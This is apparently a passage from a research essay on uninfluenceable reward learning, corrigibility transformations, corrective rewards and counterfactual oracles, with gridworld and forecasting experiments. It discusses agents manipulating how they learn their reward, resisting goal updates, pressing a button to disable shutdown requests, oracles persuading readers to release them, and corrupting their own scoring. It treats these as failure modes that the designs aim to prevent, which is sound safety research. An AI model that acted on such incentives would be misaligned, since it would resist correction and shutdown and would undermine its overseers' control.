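Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, because an agent can't change its expected beliefs about which environment it is in. Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues gives a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with a prior over the full set of deterministic environments. Both processes give each observation the same probability after any history and action, and both have the same average reward function after each complete history. An agent therefore has the same optimal behaviour under both.

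Only the averages have to match, and the individual reward functions can be strange. For the child with independent parents, the paper gives this replacement, where R_B rewards banking and R_D medicine:

- If both parents would say "banker", the reward is 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D.
- If both would say "doctor", it is 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B.
- If they would disagree, it is 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D.

After the mother says "banker", the child doesn't know whether the father would have agreed, and the average of the two remaining rewards is R_B. The child behaves as before, but one of the rewards now penalises success in medicine, although neither parent suggested such a penalty. The chess player would also behave as before and reverse its reward, so redescribing its learning as uninfluenceable doesn't remove the manipulation.

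The construction behind Theorem 4 doesn't preserve joint results either. It draws the answer to each sequence of actions independently, so parents who always agree in the original environment agree half the time in the constructed one. Armstrong's 2018 construction would keep them in agreement.

### Standard and counterfactual agents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also use a default policy to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what was in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect the reward. If it refers to what will be there in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. If it refers to what would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't change the reward.

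Applying this requires working out which reward the default policy would lead to in each possible environment. The agent then learns its reward by learning which environment it is in. Randomness within an environment would cause the same problem as in μ. The paper's experiment has only four environments, one for each pair of parental answers, and all are deterministic.

The experiment takes place on a grid of twelve squares. From the starting square, the father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Money lies one step north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and until then its reward is an equal mixture of the two. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so its reward is whatever she would say. For each setup, the researchers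 trained agents 1,000 times with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Measured by the mother's answer, the optimal policies earn:

| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |

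When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent walks to the mother first, because its reward doesn't change until it has asked. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. It keeps its mixed reward by not asking and collects the money for a nominal reward of 4.9, although this is worth −0.1 under the doctor reward.

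When all four pairs are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Its nominal reward is 5.2, but its true reward is 2.45 because the paper stipulates that the mother's answer is correct, and the father disagrees with her half the time. If the paper had instead stipulated that the father's answer was correct and the agents behaved as before, the standard agent would get 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. An agent that learned what the mother wanted and did the opposite would be just as uninfluenceable as the counterfactual agent. In the remaining setup, where the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and get 5.2.

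### Values that form later

A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* raised the more basic objection that people construct their ultimate values through reflection over time, so these values aren't a fact about the starting state that an agent could discover. Another commenter replied that the values are already implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain is running, and asked why the person should care now about the result of a long process of reflection if the values appeared only at the end of it.

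The objector then limited the claim to "ambitious" values, about how the universe should go in the long run, which become coherent only through reflection. "Narrow" values, such as having a nice time, staying in control of one's AI systems, or caring about one's own reflection, may well exist at the start. The brain's algorithm produces both a person's behaviour and, later, their ambitious values, so a method that assumes these values cause the behaviour has the wrong model.

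The theorem answers part of this objection. The starting state of a deterministic version includes the outcomes of all later chance events, so it fixes what a person would conclude after reflecting, for each way the agent might behave. But those conclusions might differ depending on the agent's behaviour, in which case the designer's choice of default policy determines which one counts. Armstrong made a similar point in reply, writing that narrow values are the same in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious values depend much more on the details.

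Some recent theory still assumes that the agent cannot influence the human's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. It draws the human's goal at random together with the starting state. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human act badly at first and improve with experience, while the agent tries to infer the reward behind the behaviour.

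*Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows an AI system to change what people want. The system tries to improve people's estimated well-being under limits on its policies, including limits on how far it may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. Uninfluenceable learning is stricter because the agent's behaviour can't affect the correct reward at all.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proposes that an agent should keep updating its reward as it interacts with its designer. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Uninfluenceable learning avoids this, but it requires settling a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

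Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, leaves the goal open to change and tries to remove the agent's reason to resist. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse updates to its goal. Its immediate reward is the predicted long-run value of that action under its original goal, calculated as if it had refused updates, plus a small bonus if it actually accepted them. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward.

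In one gridworld, the path to a target crosses a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Since the prediction already assumes that the agent refuses, pressing the button only wastes time, so the best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any shutdown request. In a version of this test, agents trained with this reward usually behaved as intended, while agents given standard training almost never did, even with extra rewards for accepting updates. In a second test, about picking fruit, large rewards for accepting updates worked nearly as well as Hudson's method.

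This design doesn't need a deterministic version. The predicted value is an average over possible futures, so if the original goal depends only on what the agent observes, any two equivalent environments give the same reward, even if their counterfactuals differ. The design does require that blocking an update leave the agent worse off, because an agent that can disable requests without losing anything has no reason to prefer leaving them on.

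## Corrective rewards, random checks and counterfactual oracles

Like Hudson's design, three designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke described in 2017 need only ordinary equivalence. They depend on the probabilities of what one agent will see next, not on how the same chance event would have turned out after a different action.

### Paying the agent for a change of goal

Suppose a designer wants an agent to pursue a reward R until turn t and a different reward R′ afterwards. An agent that maximises R has a reason to block the change, and one that foresees earning R′ has a reason to start preparing for it early. Armstrong and O'Rourke remove both incentives with a single corrective reward, which the agent receives just after turn t:

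C(h) = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h)

Here h is the history at that moment, V\*(R, h) is the expected R under the best policy for R, and V(R′, π_A, h) is the expected R′ under the agent's own policy π_A. The agent maximises R′ + C. Before the change, the R′ it expects to earn cancels with the R′ that C subtracts. This leaves only V\*(R, h), so the agent does best to act as if R would apply for ever. After the change, the agent has already received C, so only R′ matters.

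For the concert robot, let R be the door penalties and R′ the bar reward. If the robot gives a wristband and it stays on, the robot expects to earn 1 at the bar, so C is 0 − 1 = −1, and the later sale brings the sum of C and the bar reward to 0. If it refuses a wristband and staff don't step in, C and the bar reward are both 0. Only the door penalties then differ between the two choices. For a customer who looks adult, they average 1/300 for giving a wristband and 2/300 for refusing one. The robot therefore decides at the door by how old customers look, and later serves everyone who has a wristband.

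C compares two averages, not what happened with what would have happened under R. Take the environments μ and μ″ from the two-action example, and suppose that R gives a reward of 1 if action 0 leads to outcome 1, while R′ gives a reward of 1 if action 1 leads to outcome 1. If the goal changes just before the agent acts, C is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 in both environments. A designer who wanted to compensate the agent for the R it would have received on that particular occasion would have to choose between μ and μ″, because the compensation would always equal the R′ received in μ″ but would be independent of it in μ.

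A similar correction works when the reward stays the same but somebody overrides the agent's next action. The learning algorithm Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, so overrides distort what it learns. If a is the action the agent would have taken in state s and a′ is the one imposed on it, adding αγ[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] to the update removes the distortion. Q is the estimated long-run value of an action, α the learning rate and γ the discount on future rewards. Both Q-values are averages, so this correction doesn't need joint outcomes either. Q-learning needs no correction because it always updates towards the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent actually takes.

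An agent with corrective rewards would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting C, so it has no reason to keep C in place. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected R′, which should make C more stable.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, uses no corrective rewards. People can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal, but the agent plans in a model where the current reward function always applies, whatever anyone types. In Holtman's example, the agent can either make ten paperclips or enter a new reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per turn. An ordinary planner would enter the new function, but Holtman's agent makes paperclips. Holtman had earlier built an agent with a compensating term in its reward, and finds that the new design behaves identically but is easier to understand. The new design protects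 only the terminal's signal, though, so the agent might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal to make more paperclips.

### A check in one case out of a hundred

The policy counterfactual, which makes the robot's reward depend on an imagined default policy, prevents staff from using wristbands to overrule the robot. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "causal counterfactual" restores that control by counting the bar reward only for customers whom staff check. The robot gets +1 for serving a checked adult, −1 for serving a checked minor, and 0 for serving anyone else. It usually can't tell whether staff checked a customer, because a check leaves no trace unless the wristband was wrong. Its reward for serving is therefore the probability of Y₀, "staff checked this customer, who is an adult", minus the probability of Y₁, "staff checked this customer, who is a minor".

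Suppose a customer looks adult, the robot gives them a wristband and it stays on. As before, the customer is then an adult with probability 200/299. Staff check one adult in a hundred, so the probability of Y₀ is 1/100 × 200/299 = 2/299. The probability of Y₁ is 0, since staff would have removed a minor's wristband. The expected reward for serving is therefore 2/299, which is small but enough for the robot to serve. If staff remove the wristband, Y₁ is certain and the reward for serving is −1. If they give a wristband to a customer the robot had refused, the reward for serving is 1. In both cases, the robot follows the staff's decision.

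To prove that the robot can't affect Y₀, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the check a hidden variable in the starting state. They cite Armstrong's 2018 paper for the claim that the new model is equivalent to the old one. The new model has four starting states, and Y₀ means that the world began in "adult, check". As with the policy counterfactual, Y₀ now depends only on the starting state, so the robot can't expect to make it more or less likely.

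For a customer who looks adult, Y₀ starts at 2/300. If the robot gives a wristband, it stays on with probability 299/300, which raises Y₀ to 2/299, and otherwise Y₀ falls to 0. If the robot refuses, staff put a wristband on with probability 2/300, which raises Y₀ to 1, and otherwise Y₀ falls to 0. The average Y₀ and the expected reward at the bar are both 2/300 whichever the robot does, so only the door penalties influence its choice at the door.

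None of this depends on whether staff would check the same customers after a wristband as after a refusal. Separate draws for the two cases would give the same probabilities. But the designer needs to know that staff ignore the wristband when choosing whom to check. If they checked only customers with the wrong wristband status, the robot would see the same things, but it could make Y₀ impossible by giving an adult a wristband. The designer can settle this question by watching the staff, but could not settle a question about joint outcomes that way.

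The method also requires that the robot never be certain that no check took place. If it could see the checks, it would have nothing to gain or lose by serving 99 out of every 100 customers.

### Acting as if an event were impossible

Rewarding the robot only in checked cases makes it act as if staff checked everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general version of this for any unriggable event Z. An agent that maximises R and believes Z to be impossible behaves in the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs that receives a constant c if Z happens and R if it doesn't. After a history h, the second agent's expected reward under policy π is

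c × P(Z | h) + P(not Z | h) × V(R, π, h, given not Z)

No policy can change P(Z | h), because Z is unriggable. The best policy therefore maximises the last factor, which is the expected reward of an agent that has ruled out Z. In the paper's example, an agent gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, since the bet affects its reward only if the coin lands tails.

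In another version of the concert example, the door penalties also count only if staff check. The average penalty for asking for a card is then 1/100 instead of 1. The average penalty for going by looks is 1/300, so the robot still doesn't ask. If the robot could influence whether staff check, the theorem would no longer apply, and the robot might try to attract or avoid checks, depending on how c compared with its expected R.

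### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. A forecast that a company will fail might scare off investors and so come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worse case, in which at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release the system, and release would bring the system the highest possible reward.

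Their counterfactual oracle receives no reward for any answer that people read. With a small probability, an erasure event E hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits until the true value of F, the quantity in question, is known and scores the oracle's answer o against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

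The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best answer is the expected value of F. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g, one such rule is

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

Let m be E(F | E), the expected value of F given erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so m doesn't depend on o. The oracle's expected reward is therefore

P(E) × [g(o) + (m − o) g′(o)]

The expression in brackets is the height, at m, of the tangent to the curve g at o. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below it everywhere except where they touch, so the expression is largest when o = m. For example, if g(o) = o², the expression equals m² − (o − m)². The oracle therefore does best by reporting E(F | E), the average value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Making erasure rarer doesn't change the best answer, but it gives less feedback to an oracle that is still learning.

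Since the answer has no effect on whether erasure happens, we can treat erasure as a coin flip whose result is part of the starting state. "People read the answer" is then an unriggable event, and the oracle always gets a reward of 0 when it happens. By the theorem above, the oracle acts as if nobody would read what it writes.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this oracle as a "twin network", with one world in which people read the answer and another in which nobody does. Twin networks are normally used to compare two outcomes under the same luck, which would require counterfactual equivalence. But the oracle's score depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer. Suppose luck adds 1 to a company's profit or subtracts 1. The oracle's forecast is the same whether publishing it would leave that luck unchanged or cause a new random draw. But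 a shareholder who asks how much a published forecast changed this year's profit needs to know whether the luck stayed the same or was drawn again.

### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people do read it, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

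The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in the episodes where people read the forecast. Under the profit rule, if a forecast exactly matches what a company would earn with the forecast unread, the company earns 30% more than that when people read it. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the mean squared error for read forecasts is about 19.

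For the company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle scored on published forecasts would have an incentive to give that forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6 and is wrong about what happens next, which is a drawback of removing its incentive to steer events.

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this and suggest another design for some other questions. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle picks from a short list of answers the designers consider safe, and gets its reward after people have read its choice. It works best for questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

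The counterfactual oracle also needs an automatic scoring system that resists manipulation, because in erased episodes the oracle can still gain by corrupting its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system is secure. They also restrict the oracle to questions that designers can specify fully and check afterwards. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for instance, people must test the treatment in every erased episode, even though they haven't seen the oracle's answer.

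They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Suppose the second oracle forecasts 6 for the company above and people read that forecast. The company then earns 7.8, so the first oracle learns to say 7.8 instead of 6. If two oracles answer every question and have separate erasure draws, each will usually learn from a world in which people have read the other's forecast. Under the profit rule, their forecasts would push each other up towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling value that the design is meant to avoid. A single draw that erases both answers would prevent this.

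### Erasure in the planning model only

In Holtman's version of the oracle, people in the real world always see the answer. The answer is erased only in the oracle's planning model, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle chooses the answer that would best predict events in that model.

This avoids wasting any answers, but the learning system has to predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having seen it happen. Two models can fit all the oracle's records and still disagree about this, so the choice of model matters again. An experiment can settle this choice, unlike the one between μ and μ″. An agent could tell the models apart by showing people a blank screen, so they aren't equivalent even in the ordinary sense. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures are such an experiment, and Holtman describes them as a kind of exploration. Holtman also suggests learning from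 occasions when people asked about something else, since an answer to a different question may be as uninformative to them as a blank screen.

### Forecasts that people do read

A predictor can seem to improve when people see its predictions and change their behaviour. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeated a choice task five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants' behaviour shifted. This rise would not have counted as an improvement in the predictor if only erased predictions had been scored.

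*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how well a model can generalise when its predictions change what it is predicting. It finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual oracle's answer "describes the wrong world" as soon as somebody reads it. People consult an oracle to act on its answers, so Heitzig wants a forecast that still holds after publication. But several forecasts may do so. If a start-up's chance of success would be 0.1 after a forecast of 0.1 and 0.9 after a forecast of 0.9, the oracle's choice between them largely determines whether the company succeeds.

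Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of values chosen by a fixed rule. The rule picks the smallest set that contains exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers adopted any part of it, including the outcome if they learned nothing. If answers must be intervals, this gives the range from 6 to 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6, provided the effect of announcing a range always lies within the range of effects of the single forecasts in it. In a version of the start-up example where the chance is 0.4 without a forecast, the smallest set includes 0.1 but misses 0.9. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives the range from 0.1 to 0.9, which is even-handed but tells the founder very little.

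*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) keeps single forecasts but makes predictors compete in a zero-sum game to try to remove their incentive to steer events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on training instead. Its predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a given answer, but never receives a training signal based on the consequences of its own answers. If several answers would come true, separate software chooses between them using criteria that people can audit.

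Ordinary equivalence is again enough for an oracle of this kind, because each estimate concerns the result of releasing one answer. But the predictor must also be right about answers that nobody has released, and Holtman's oracle has the same difficulty with blank screens. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the same approach in *The Scientist AI* and call evaluating such hypothetical answers accurately an open problem.
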